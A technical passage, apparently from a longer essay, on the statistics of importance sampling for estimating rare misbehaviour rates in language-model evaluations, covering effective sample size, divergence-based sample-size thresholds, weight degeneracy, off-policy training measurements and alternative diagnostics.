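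### How many samples are enough

The ESS measures how informative an existing sample is. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) showed how large a sample must be before the estimate can be trusted, which is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the target from the proposal.

The KL divergence L is the average of log w under the target. If log w stays close to this average, nearly all target conversations have a weight near e^L, so they are about e^L times as common in the target as in the log. Since they make up nearly all of the target, they make up only about e^−L of the log. We therefore need about e^L logged conversations to expect one that is typical of the target.

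The theorem makes this precise. For a sample of size n = e^(L+t), with t ≥ 0, the expected absolute error of the estimate is at most

‖h‖ · [ e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log w > L + t/2) ]

Here the probability is taken under the target, and ‖h‖ is the root mean square of h under the target, which is at most 1 for a yes-or-no label. The bound becomes small once t is large compared with the spread of log w. Conversely, if n = e^(L−t) and t is again large compared with the spread, the average weight in the sample will probably be well below its true value of 1. The threshold for n is therefore e^L, up to a factor set by the spread of log w. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result for self-normalised estimates.

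One of their examples has the same form as ours. KL divergences of independent attributes add, and each attribute contributes 0.223 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Ten attributes give 2.23 nats and a threshold of e^2.23, or about 9 conversations. The alternative is to use the chi-squared divergence plus 1, which equals the mean squared weight. For ten attributes, this is 1.5625¹⁰, or about 87. With twenty attributes, the two figures are about 87 and 7,500. The second figure is always the square of the first in this example because the target has each attribute in exactly half of its conversations.

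The two figures differ because the KL criterion depends on the typical target conversation, which has five of the ten attributes and a weight of 9.3, while the mean squared weight depends much more on conversations with extreme weights. About 68% of the mean squared weight comes from conversations with eight or more attributes, which make up 5.5% of the target and 0.008% of the log. A sample that misses those conversations can still give a fair estimate of a common behaviour, but the estimator's variance is an average over all possible samples, including the rare ones that contain them.

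Nine conversations may still be too few. The standard deviation of the log-weights under the target is 2.2, or a factor of about 9 in either direction, so the threshold could lie anywhere from 1 to about 80. Conversations with at least five attributes make up 62% of the target, yet about three in four samples of nine conversations from the log would contain none of these. The theorem is more informative in larger problems because the divergence grows in proportion to the number of attributes, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With 100 attributes, the threshold is about 5 billion, and although that could be off by a factor of about 1,000 either way, a log of any realistic size would be too small.

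*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) shows that samples smaller than the chi-squared divergence fail, but the test that exposes the failure includes estimating the average of the weight itself. Estimating the average of a judge's label, which is always 0 or 1, is much less demanding. The KL criterion is therefore better for deciding whether an estimate of a common behaviour has any chance of working. The chi-squared divergence matters more for the estimate's precision once the sample is large. It is also the more cautious criterion, since the KL divergence is never greater than log(1 + chi-squared).

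Agapiou and colleagues bound the estimate's error for every behaviour the judge might score. For a rate between 0 and 1, their bound implies that the mean squared error is at most the mean squared weight divided by n. In the log of 100,000 conversations, the typical error is therefore below about 1 percentage point with five attributes, 3 points with ten and 27 points with twenty. The actual error is often smaller. For example, if a behaviour occurs in 1% of conversations whatever their attributes, the standard error of its estimated rate is about 0.3 points with ten shifted attributes, compared with 0.03 points without the shift.

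For rare behaviours, an error that is small in absolute terms may still be larger than the rate itself. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore have a separate theorem for the relative error, which uses the divergence of the target restricted to the behaviour. If the 1% behaviour is unrelated to the attributes, the restriction multiplies the threshold by 100, from about 9 to about 930. If it mostly occurs in conversations with many attributes, the threshold rises further. A sample that is large enough for one behaviour may therefore be too small for another, even though the weights are the same.

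The two criteria sometimes give similar answers. When all ten attributes are required, every matching conversation has the same weight, so the log-weights have no spread under the target and both criteria give 1/0.2¹⁰, or about 9.8 million conversations. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) applied both criteria to rare events in physical systems with random noise. They found that as the noise shrank, the two required sample sizes grew at the same rate, though with different constants and assumptions.

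### When one sample takes all the weight

Weather forecasters ran into weight degeneracy long before evaluators of language models did. A *particle filter* keeps a set of possible states of the atmosphere, called particles, and weights each by how probable it makes the latest observations. This is likelihood weighting, with each measurement as a condition. A forecast may involve millions of variables, so each weight is a product of many factors.

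Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, simulated a simple version in which they drew each particle from a normal distribution in d dimensions and observed every dimension with normal noise. They used d^2.5 particles, which is 316 for 10 dimensions, about 17,700 for 50 and 100,000 for 100. In each of 400 runs per setting, they recorded the largest share of the weight held by any one particle. That share moved towards 1 as the dimension grew, even though the number of particles also grew. They report that, for this normal model, the largest share tends to 1 unless the number of particles grows exponentially with the dimension.

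When one sample holds all the weight, the self-normalised estimate of a misbehaviour rate equals the judge's label for that sample, so it is either 0% or 100%.

*Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) gives a short explanation. The log-weight is a sum over many dimensions, so it is roughly normal, with a standard deviation σ that grows as √d. Among N draws from a standard normal distribution, the gap between the largest and the second largest is typically about 1/√(2 log N). The largest weight therefore exceeds the second largest by a factor of around

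exp( σ / √(2 log N) )

With N = 100,000 samples, √(2 ln N) is 4.8. The largest weight is then roughly three times the second largest if σ is 5, and more than 60 times if σ is 20. Increasing N to 10 million raises the square root only to 5.7, which reduces the ratio for σ = 20 to about 34. More samples help very slowly because the ratio depends on N only through the square root of its logarithm.

Bengtsson and colleagues tested whether observation noise with heavier tails would prevent the collapse, as weather researchers had hoped, since it penalises a poor match less severely. With Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, the collapse was slower but still visible at 400 dimensions with 3.2 million particles. They also doubt that resampling, the usual remedy, solves the problem in very large systems, where the weights can collapse after a single round of observations.

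### Redundant, small and conflicting conditions

The law multiplies identical factors only because the running example's attributes are independent and all shift by the same amount, so an evaluator can't rely on keeping the number of conditions low. Agapiou and colleagues argue that blaming "dimension" for the failure of importance sampling is meaningless unless one defines dimension carefully. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) supports this argument. In its simplest simulated system, a filter with 200 dimensions needs at least 10¹¹ particles, but the paper's theory ties the required number to the variance of the log-likelihood of the observations rather than to the dimension.

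Consider again the medical assistant, where conditioning on the phrase "titrate to effect" reduced the ESS to about 17% of the sample. Now add a second phrase, which experts again use with probability 0.3 and novices with probability 0.01, and suppose that an expert who uses one phrase is no more likely than other experts to use the other. The law for independent conditions would predict 0.17², or about 3%. The calculation is instead:

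| Phrases required | Weight of an expert | Weight of a novice | Experts among matching users | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 77% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 99% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.000001 | 99.9% | 10% |

After the first phrase, most of the weight is on experts, and after the second nearly all of it is, so a third changes the weights very little. The KL divergence rises from 1.25 nats to 2.23 and then to 2.30, close to its limit of log 10. The ESS levels off at 10% because experts are a tenth of the sample and all have the same weight.

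This benefit depends on inserting the phrases and weighting the users. If the evaluator instead lets simulated users write freely and keeps only the conversations that contain every required phrase, the share kept falls from 3.9% with one phrase to 0.9% with two and 0.27% with three, because even an expert rarely uses all three. Real profiles also vary more than the two types here. Some experts will be more likely than others to use a given phrase, so in practice the ESS would keep falling somewhat rather than stop at exactly 10%.

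Redundant attributes can also mislead an evaluator who works from a log. Suppose two attributes always occur together, both in the log and in the target. Shifting both from 20% to 50% lowers the ESS no more than shifting one, and the correct weights are still 2.5 with the pair and 0.625 without it. If the evaluator assumes independence and multiplies the two attributes' weights, they become 6.25 and 0.39. The ESS falls to 31% instead of 64%, and the estimate is wrong because a self-normalised average gives 80% of the total weight to records with the pair, which make up only 50% of the target. With the misbehaviour rates used earlier, 1% with the attribute and 0.1% without, the estimate would be 0.82% instead of 0.55%.

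Conditions that conflict have the opposite effect. Suppose two attributes each appear in 20% of logged conversations but appear together in only 1%, compared with the 4% expected under independence. If the target has each attribute independently at 50%, a quarter of its conversations have both, and each logged conversation with both gets a weight of 25. The ESS is then 14% of the sample size, compared with 41% if the attributes were independent in the log. Two conflicting conditions can therefore reduce the ESS almost as much as five independent ones, which reduce it to 11%.

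The size of each shift also matters. Raising an attribute from 20% to 30% keeps 94% of the ESS. Twenty such shifts leave 30%, which is more than five shifts from 20% to 50% leave. If each new condition has a smaller effect than the last, the total loss of ESS may be limited. For example, if the first attribute has the usual chi-squared divergence of 0.5625, the second a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on, the ESS never falls below 45%, however many attributes we add. Agapiou and colleagues show that many scientific problems behave this way, with thousands of variables but only a few that have much influence on the weights.

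Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which long sequences need only a small sample. The target is the uniform distribution over paths that move only up or right from one corner of an n × n grid to the opposite corner. The proposal chooses between the two directions with equal probability until the path reaches a far edge, after which the remaining steps are forced. Each path has 2n steps, but the required sample size grows only as √n. On a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, where each path has 2,000 steps, the threshold sample size is about 14, because the proposal is close to the target for most of the path.

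The total divergence between the target and the proposal is therefore a better guide than the number of conditions. But it's much harder to calculate, because it requires the joint distribution of all the conditions in both populations.

### Response length

The same arithmetic applies within a single response. If one model (the proposal) generates the responses and another is the target, a response's weight is the product of its token ratios. Each ratio is a token's probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. *VESPO* (2026), a method for training a language model on samples from an earlier version of itself, addresses the problem that the variance of this product grows exponentially with response length.

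The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token. Suppose each token contributes 0.01 nats, a small divergence at which token probabilities typically differ by about 14% if the log-ratios are roughly normal. Over 1,000 tokens, the total is 10 nats, and the required sample size is about e¹⁰, or 22,000 responses. The required sample size would be about 3 responses at 100 tokens and about 485 million at 2,000 tokens.

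If the log-ratios are roughly normal, their spread gives the figure of 22,000 responses a margin of nearly 90-fold in either direction. The mean squared weight is again the square of the KL figure, or about 485 million at 1,000 tokens. The estimate begins to work at around 22,000 responses, but a precise one may need far more.

Response length, like the number of conditions, is only a proxy for divergence. If a proposal differs from the target by 0.1 nats at each of the first 20 tokens and then matches it exactly, the total divergence is 2 nats however long the response is, and the threshold is about 7 samples. Differences spread evenly over a long response require many more samples, and any change to a model's parameters may produce them.

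Unequal response lengths can also cause degeneracy if the evaluator compares weights before all responses are finished. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a training method in which the log-weight falls at every token. A finished response keeps its weight while unfinished ones continue to lose theirs, so short responses gain an advantage unrelated to their quality. In a controlled test, the same model served as student and teacher, which made the decrease per token identical across responses. The ESS was still only 8.4% of the sample, and the weighted average length was 25.9 tokens below the unweighted average. Applying the same average decrease to finished responses as to unfinished ones raised the ESS to 99.7% and nearly eliminated the difference in length.

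### Measurements from off-policy training

Reinforcement learning provides recent measurements of how quickly weights degenerate in real language models. One copy of the model (the sampler) writes responses, and another (the trainer) learns from their scores. To save time, many systems let the sampler run on parameters that are several updates old. The training is then *off-policy*, meaning that the model being trained is not the one that wrote the responses. Importance weights correct for the difference, with the current model as the target and the older one as the proposal.

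Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics using responses sampled up to 10 updates earlier. They capped the weight of each whole response at 8 for training but measured the ESS with uncapped weights. The ESS declined and then collapsed, so that a few responses dominated each update. The KL divergence between sampler and trainer then rose sharply, and accuracy dropped. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B followed the same course on school mathematics with a lag of up to 12 updates. In a third task, with tool calls and responses of up to 12,000 tokens, training collapsed with a lag of only two updates. Longer responses would be expected to tolerate less lag because the weight is a product over tokens, although the tasks differed in more than length.

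The order of events and the success of a remedy both support the view that degenerate weights caused the failure. When Huang and colleagues reduced the size of each update in line with the square root of the ESS, and also changed the baseline they subtracted from the rewards, training stayed stable with lags of up to 128 updates. In training, bad updates can widen the gap between the models, which makes later updates worse. This doesn't happen when an evaluator compares two fixed models. For evaluation, the more useful result is how little the models had to diverge before a few responses carried most of the weight.

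Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this divergence for individual tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic puzzles while the sampler kept its initial parameters. The ESS of the token weights fell below half at the eleventh update, when the divergence had reached 0.15 nats per token. At the same update, the model began to drift from the one ordinary training would have produced. Because a few tokens had very large ratios, the ESS fell sooner than it would have if the log-ratios had been normally distributed. In that case, it would have stayed above half until the divergence reached 0.35 nats per token, three updates later.

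These weights are for single tokens, but an evaluator usually needs the weight of a whole response. If each token contributes 0.15 nats, a 100-token response has a divergence of 15 nats, which puts the threshold at more than 3 million samples. This figure is rough because Li and colleagues measured the divergence of the sampler from the trainer, while the theorem uses the reverse direction. But even half the divergence would put the threshold at about 1,800 samples.

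*Probe the Harness* (2026) reports a far more extreme case, in which the sampler was refreshed only every 96 updates and its divergence from the trainer reached 7 to 9 nats per token. Even at 7 nats, importance weighting would need about 1,100 samples for a single token. In these runs, a setting in the training software had switched off the limit on how strongly each token could affect an update, so ordinary training may not drift this far.

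*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same mathematics to justify giving stored responses less priority as they age. The ESS of n stored responses is at most about n · e^(−KL), so their value falls at least exponentially as the KL divergence between the current model and the version that generated them grows.

Weights can degenerate even when the sampler and trainer have the same parameters. Li and colleagues also ran a sampler that stored the trainer's parameters in FP8, a lower-precision number format. The gap was only about 0.02 nats per token and stayed constant during training, but it added up to 8.9 nats over long responses. If we treat that sum as the KL divergence, the threshold is about 7,300 responses. An evaluator who samples from a compressed copy of a model and computes the target probabilities with the full-precision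 version may therefore need thousands of long responses just to correct for rounding.

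## What effective sample size measures and what it misses

With ten shifted attributes, the log of 100,000 conversations has an effective sample size (ESS) of about 1,150. ESS depends only on the weights, so it is the same whether the evaluator is counting wrong doses or rude replies. This makes it easy to compute, but the precision of an estimate also depends on the behaviour. Even with the same weights, estimates for two behaviours that occur at the same rate can differ in precision as much as estimates from samples whose sizes differ a thousandfold.

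### From a ratio of variances to a formula

Kong defined ESS in a 1992 technical report by comparing two estimates of the same quantity. One is a plain average over n samples drawn directly from the target. The other is the self-normalised estimate from n samples drawn from the proposal. Then

ESS = n × (variance of the plain average) / (variance of the self-normalised estimate)

If weighting makes the variance ten times larger, 1,000 weighted samples are worth 100 direct ones. Both variances depend on the behaviour h, and calculating them is usually about as hard as finding the rate itself. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstruct the approximations that lead from this definition to the formula in common use. For a behaviour with rate μ, they amount to five steps:

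1. Ignore the bias of the self-normalised estimate and count only its variance.
2. Replace the ratio of two sums with a straight-line approximation around its expected value (the delta method). The variance is then 1/n times the average of w(h − μ)² under the target.
3. Treat w and (h − μ)² as unrelated, so that the average of their product is the product of their averages. The average of (h − μ)² also appears in the variance of the plain average, so it cancels and the behaviour drops out.
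4. Use the fact that the average weight under the target equals the mean squared weight under the proposal. This leaves ESS ≈ n / (mean squared weight).
5. Estimate the mean squared weight from the sample, allowing for weights known only up to a constant factor. The result is ESS ≈ (Σw)² / Σw².

Kong's report stops at step 4. Elvira and colleagues looked for a published derivation of step 5 and found only a 2010 blog post by Robert.

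Step 1 can cause errors in small samples. In the expert-and-novice example, a sample of ten with no experts has an ESS of 10, the highest possible value, but estimates from such samples average 5% instead of 32%.

Step 3 matters more because more samples do not improve it. Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged in 1994 that nothing guarantees the discarded part is small. They liked the result because it does not involve h, so one number can serve for every behaviour.

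### The design effect in surveys

Survey statisticians had reached the same formula in a different way. A survey that deliberately interviews more people from small groups has to weight the answers afterwards, which makes its estimates less precise. In 1965 Leslie Kish used the term *design effect* for the variance of an estimate under the survey's actual design divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same number of people. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the effective sample size. A survey of 1,000 people with a design effect of 2 is as precise as a simple random sample of 500.

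For unequal weights, Kish's design effect is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. This equals n Σw² / (Σw)², so n / (1 + CV²) and (Σw)² / Σw² give the same effective sample size. With ten shifted attributes, the log has a design effect of about 87.

The survey version rests on a simpler argument. If the weights are fixed numbers and the answers are independent with the same variance, the variance of the weighted average is exactly the variance of a single answer divided by the ESS. Kish called such weights "haphazard", meaning unrelated to the answer being measured. Elvira and colleagues point out that importance sampling breaks these assumptions, because the weights are random and usually related to h. An evaluator tends to condition on a user's profession or the presence of a tool because it may affect how the model behaves, so the weights are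 unlikely to be haphazard.

Kish's general definition also applies to one estimate at a time, so the same survey can have a different design effect for each question. Survey statisticians have since derived formulas that allow for a correlation between the answer and the chance of selection, which the shortcut based on weights alone leaves out.

The ESS also leaves out clustering. Conversations from the same user tend to resemble each other, so five from one user carry less information than five from different users. If every user contributes five conversations and the within-user correlation is 0.2, clustering has a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Multiplying this by the design effect of the weights reduces the ESS from 1,150 to about 640.

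### Error bars

When the weights are unrelated to the behaviour, ESS converts directly into a standard error:

standard error ≈ √( μ(1 − μ) / ESS )

For a behaviour with a rate of 2%, an ESS of 1,150 gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly 1.2% to 2.8%. Shifting twenty attributes reduces the ESS to 13, which raises the standard error to about 4 points, twice the rate itself. Thirteen equally weighted samples would contain an average of about 0.26 bad conversations, so the estimate would usually be close to zero and occasionally far too high. Drawing 100,000 conversations directly from the target would give a standard error of 0.04 points.

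The effective sample size (ESS) needed depends on the rate being measured. Measuring a 2% rate to within 10% of its value takes an ESS of about 4,900, and measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to the same relative precision takes about a million.

### Same weights, different behaviours

For a yes-or-no behaviour, we can calculate exactly what step 3 discards. Let A be the average weight of the bad conversations in the target population, and B the average weight of the good ones. Without step 3, the ESS is n divided by (1 − μ)A + μB. With it, the ESS is n divided by μA + (1 − μ)B, which swaps the coefficients of A and B. For a behaviour with a rate of μ = 2%, the correct divisor is 0.98A + 0.02B, but the formula uses 0.02A + 0.98B. The formula therefore almost ignores the weights of the bad conversations, which almost entirely determine the precision of the estimate.

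The table applies this to the log with ten shifted attributes. The three behaviours all have a rate of 1.1% in the target and differ only in where they occur.

| Where the model misbehaves | ESS from the formula | ESS by the definition | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% of all conversations, whatever their attributes | 1,150 | 1,150 | 0.3 |
| 20% of those with eight or more attributes | 1,150 | 94 | 1.1 |
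| 20% of those with two or fewer attributes | 1,150 | 92,500 | 0.03 |

In the second row, the standard error is as large as the rate, but an evaluator who trusted the formula would report a standard error of 0.3 points. Understating the error is more worrying than overstating it, and it is also a likely mistake, since a model may well misbehave most in unusual combinations of circumstances. In the third row, the estimate is far more precise than the formula indicates, because the log has plenty of conversations with few attributes.

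An evaluator who has already labelled the samples doesn't need step 3. Elvira and colleagues note that the same samples can supply estimates that keep h, at no extra sampling cost, as can the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random redraws of the data. Stopping at step 2 gives

standard error ≈ √( Σ wᵢ²(hᵢ − μ̂)² ) / Σ wᵢ

This is better than the usual formula when the sample contains a reasonable number of bad conversations. It fails when the sample contains none, because the estimate and its standard error are then both zero.

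### The upper and lower limits

The formula always gives a value between 1 and n, but the ratio of variances can fall outside that range. If the estimate for the behaviour in the third row divides by n instead of by the sum of the weights, it is as precise as an estimate from about 880,000 direct samples, nearly nine times the actual size of the log. The log contains about 13,600 bad conversations of this kind, whereas 100,000 conversations drawn from the target would contain about 1,100.

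The tampered model that misbehaves half the time is a more extreme case. Its 100 responses were worth a million direct samples, but the formula gives them an ESS of 50, as if half of them had been wasted. Self-normalising the estimate would double its error and reduce the equivalent number of direct samples to about 250,000, but the ESS would still be 50.

The ESS formula always gives at least 1, which hides failures. An estimator with infinite variance has a true ESS of zero. Even when the variance is finite, a sample with a computed ESS of 1 may be worth far less than one direct sample.

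Elvira and colleagues compare the formula with the true ratio for estimating the mean of a standard normal target. When the proposal has the same width as the target but a different centre, the formula always overstates the ESS, and the error grows with the distance between the centres. In large samples the formula is too high by a factor of 1 + m², where m is that distance in standard deviations, which gives a factor of 2 at one standard deviation and 10 at three.

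When the proposal has the right centre but is too wide, the formula can underestimate the ESS instead. If the proposal is twice as wide as the target, the formula gives an ESS of 66% of the sample size, but the true value is about 116% because the wider proposal produces more of the distant values that contribute most to the variance. Elvira and colleagues use this case to dispute the common belief that a low ESS always means failure.

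Even a correct ESS measures the estimate's precision only relative to direct sampling from the target, which may itself be too imprecise to be useful. If a log of 100,000 samples is drawn from the target itself, all weights are 1 and the ESS is 100,000 by both the formula and the definition. But for a behaviour with a rate of 1 in a million, about 90% of such logs would contain no example.

A low ESS is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, especially when the evaluator wants to measure many behaviours with the same weights. It may be a false alarm if the proposal was built to produce the behaviour being measured. A high ESS shows only that the weights in the sample are fairly even.

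### Where the samples lie

The ESS formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same value for 1,000 different conversations as for 1,000 copies of one, provided the weights are the same. This matters for methods that *resample*, meaning they draw a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights and then give every member the same weight. The ESS then rises immediately to n, even if the new set is n copies of one sample.

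Other measures based on the weights have the same defect, partly by design. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, show that ESS rises as the distance between the normalised weights and a set of equal weights shrinks, and they build alternatives from other distances. They argue that any such measure must be unaffected by the order of the samples, reach its maximum of n when all weights are equal, and fall to 1 when one sample has all the weight. They also consider it desirable that repeating the whole set of weights M times multiplies the ESS by M. This is reasonable if the new samples are independent and happen to have the same weights, but if they are copies, the measure counts the same information M times.

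This does less harm when people use ESS to decide when to resample, as many do. Resampling too often wastes computation and reduces diversity, so algorithms commonly wait until the ESS falls below a set fraction of n. Martino and colleagues report that theoretical studies have found that monitoring the ESS is enough to prevent a particle filter from collapsing. That decision depends on how even the weights are, but an evaluator who reports a misbehaviour rate needs to know more than that.

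### A high ESS and an estimate of zero

Liu and colleagues provide an example using their weighted-ensemble method, which grows many partial responses in parallel. At intervals, the method sorts the responses into groups, copying some and dropping others while preserving each group's total weight. In one test, TinyStories-33M, a small language model trained on children's stories, continued a story about a girl who tries to open an old cabinet. A classifier labeled each 20-token continuation as toxic or not. About a million plain samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, or only 13 toxic continuations.

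Each run of the method used 14,336 partial responses. The table compares grouping them at random, grouping them by toxicity score, and grouping them first by the model's internal activations and later by score. The last row covers the three versions of this combined approach in the main comparison.

| Grouping | ESS | Runs that returned zero | Error of the average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,085 | 91.2% | 72.8% |
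| Toxicity score | 751 | 5.9% | 49.7% |
| Activations, then score | 751–764 | 2.9–8.8% | 1.0–4.3% |

Random grouping had by far the highest ESS but was useless in practice. Its average over all runs was 2.14 × 10⁻⁵, so the few runs that found anything toxic must have averaged about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, roughly twenty times the reference. ESS also did not distinguish between the other two approaches, although one had a much larger error.

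This is probably because random groups have similar total weights, so copying and dropping responses leaves the weights fairly even. A useful grouping puts promising responses into groups with little weight, and the method then makes many copies of them. This makes the weights less even, so the ESS falls when the method works as intended.

The study's appendix defines ESS over toxic samples only and sets it to zero if there are none, but the 4,085 reported for random grouping cannot have been calculated that way. Random grouping produced toxic continuations in 0.1% of cases, or about 14 per run, and an ESS restricted to those samples could not exceed their number. The ESS column almost certainly covers all samples. Results for a second story opening support this, since random grouping again had an ESS of exactly 4,085 even though it returned zero in 95% of runs. The ESS values for harmful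 requests to larger models do fit the stated definition. They run from 0 to about 6 in the main comparison and are 0 where a method found nothing. Comparing ESS values across papers, or even across tables in one paper, therefore requires checking which samples they include.

### Large weights that never appear

The proposal rarely produces the samples whose weights would reveal a problem. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy distribution in which the proposal concentrates on one side of the region where the behaviour occurs and rarely samples the other. Most batches contain nothing from the rarely sampled side, so the chi-squared divergence estimated from them is far too low. This estimate is least reliable where coverage is worst. The usual ESS is n divided by one plus the estimated divergence, so it is too high in the same cases.

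The earlier example with two bad responses, A and B, illustrates this numerically. Each makes up half of the bad behaviour under the target, but the tampered model produces A about 500 times as often as B. Among bad responses alone, the true chi-squared divergence of the target from the proposal is about 124. A batch of 100 responses contains about 50 bad ones, and nine in ten batches contain no B. All the bad responses in those batches have the same weight, so the estimated divergence is zero. If B appears once, the estimate rises to about 40. The estimate can never reach 124, because the ESS of 50 samples is at least 1, which limits the estimated divergence to 49.

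The log with ten shifted attributes shows a milder version of this problem. The theoretical ESS is 1,150, but about two in three such logs contain no conversation with nine or more attributes, and in those logs the computed ESS would be about 1,800. A single such conversation lowers it to around 900. The ESS may therefore fall as an evaluator collects more data, which suggests that the earlier value was too high.

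Yang and colleagues found that the KL divergence in the reverse direction, from the proposal to the target, is much easier to estimate. In their toy example, the estimates cluster near the true value. The reverse divergence is easy to estimate because it hardly depends on responses that the proposal rarely produces. In the A-and-B example, it is 0.68 nats among bad responses, and it would be only 0.69 if the proposal never produced B. Yang and colleagues use it during training to discourage the proposal from concentrating too much. It is suitable for that purpose, but not for checking coverage afterwards.

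### Other diagnostics

**Perplexity and the largest weight.** The *perplexity* of the weights is the exponential of their entropy:

perplexity = exp( −Σ w̄ᵢ log w̄ᵢ ), where w̄ᵢ = wᵢ / Σw

In a large sample, perplexity is close to n · e^(−KL), which is the sample size divided by Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold. The inverse of the largest normalised weight, 1 / max w̄ᵢ, is stricter than perplexity or ESS because it depends only on the most heavily weighted sample.

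The three measures can differ widely on the same data. For the log with ten shifted attributes, the perplexity is about 10,700 and the theoretical ESS is 1,150. The inverse of the largest weight is usually about 170, but it drops to about 42 if the log contains a conversation with nine attributes. Perplexity is the most relevant of the three for assessing whether the sample has reached typical conversations in the target. The largest weight shows how far a single label could move the estimate. If one conversation holds 1/42 of the weight, changing the judge's verdict on it moves the estimated rate by 2.4 percentage points. A related diagnostic fits a Pareto distribution to the largest weights and uses its shape to assess the tail. None of these measures reflects the behaviour or whether the samples differ from one another.

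**ESS among the samples that show the behaviour.** Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by |h| before applying the formula. For a yes-or-no behaviour, this keeps only the hits:

ESSₕ = (Σ wᵢhᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²hᵢ

ESSₕ also determines the estimated relative error, which is √(1/ESSₕ − 1/n) for an estimate that divides by n. With plain sampling, ESSₕ is the number of hits. The tampered model with one bad outcome has an ESSₕ of 50 from 100 samples, which correctly gives a relative error of 10%.

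In the A-and-B example, a single B reduces ESSₕ from 50 to 1.2, which clearly shows that one sample dominates the estimate. The ordinary ESS stays at 50 because the harmless responses' much larger weights dominate the formula. ESSₕ is therefore much better for a rare behaviour, but it is still 50, and so gives no warning, in the nine out of ten batches that contain no B. Yang and colleagues check the weights over the whole batch and then, once hits are frequent enough, among the hits. They warn that observed weights cannot be used to confirm coverage of responses that have not appeared.

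**The effective number of proposals.** Some methods draw from several proposals at once, and these may all end up producing similar samples. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, count how many proposals make a distinct contribution. For each sample, they add up the weight of all nearby samples and divide it by the weight of nearby samples from the same proposal. A ratio of 1 means that no other proposal covers that area. Averaging the ratios over a proposal's samples gives its redundancy ρ, and the effective number of proposals is

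1 / Σ v²ρ

where v is each proposal's share of the total weight. For five proposals with equal shares and no overlap, this gives 1 / (5 × 0.04 × 1) = 5. If all five cover the same area, ρ is 5 and the result is 1.

The test used a two-dimensional target with five separate peaks and 500 samples from each proposal. The first three measures in the table are shares of the total number of samples.

| Proposals | ESS | Perplexity | Inverse of largest weight | Effective number of proposals |
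|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, one on each peak | 79% | 86% | 20% | 5.0 |
| Five, all on the same peak | 73% | 79% | 54% | 1.0 |
| Six, in two groups of three | 79% | 85% | 28% | 2.0 |

When all five proposals covered the same peak, four-fifths of the target distribution had almost no samples, yet the effective sample size hardly changed. The inverse of the largest weight even improved.

In a second experiment, 50 proposals started in the same place and adapted over 40 rounds. One rule moved some of them whenever the ESS fell below half the sample size, which took 22 interventions per run and gave a mean squared error of 13.5. A second rule moved some when the effective number of proposals fell below 2.5, which took about one intervention per run and gave an error of 2.9. The choice of diagnostic may not explain the whole difference, because the thresholds were chosen separately and the second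 rule also selected the most redundant proposals to move.

For language models, a measure like this could show whether several differently prompted or tampered models were all producing the same kind of failure. It would need a way to judge which responses are similar, which is harder for text than for points on a plane. The measure also counts only the areas that the proposals have found, so five distinct proposals would score 5 even if the target had ten peaks.

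An evaluator can also run the whole procedure several times independently and look at the spread of the estimates. This requires no formula for the variance. It also captures error that the weights don't show, such as error from resampling and from training the proposal, as long as each run repeats those steps.

The average over runs is not enough to judge a method. On the second story opening tested by Liu and colleagues, 95% of the runs with random grouping returned zero, yet their average was only 18.4% away from the reference, closer than either of the two proposal-based methods. Yang and colleagues instead report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the true probability in 95% of runs. This measure requires a trustworthy reference value, but an evaluator without one can still report the range of estimates and the share of zeros.

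Repeating the estimate may also fail to reveal responses that every run misses. In the A-and-B example, there is a 37% chance that all ten runs of 100 samples miss B, and their estimates would then all be close to half the true rate. Comparing runs whose proposals were built differently is a stronger check, because two such proposals are less likely to undersample the same responses.

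## Reducing variance without drawing new samples

Sometimes an evaluator can't collect a better sample. The log may come from a product that has since changed, or new responses may cost too much to grade. The evaluator can still reduce the variance by changing the weights or by using other information, such as a predictor of the behaviour that takes little compute to run. Most of these methods introduce a bias or rely on an assumption that the original weights did not require.

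### Capping the weights

The simplest change is *truncation*, which puts a ceiling on the weights. Ionides proposed this rule in 2008:

w′ᵢ = min( wᵢ, √n · w̄ )

Here n is the number of samples and w̄ is their mean weight. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* that the capped estimate has finite variance whenever the weights have a finite mean, whereas the ordinary estimate also needs a finite mean square. The cap rises with n, so the bias vanishes as the sample grows. They found that the cap often lowers the weights too much in samples of practical size.

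In the log with ten shifted attributes, the mean weight is about 1, so the cap is 316. Only conversations with eight or more attributes exceed it, since their weights start at 596. They make up 5.5% of the target's mass, and the cap removes more than half of that, or 3% of the total. Capping raises the effective sample size (ESS) from 1,150 to about 2,600. The table shows the effect on three behaviours that each have a true rate of 1.1%.

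| Where the model misbehaves | Average capped estimate | Standard error, uncapped (points) | Standard error, capped (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% of all conversations | 1.1% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 20% of those with eight or more attributes | 0.5% | 1.08 | 0.41 |
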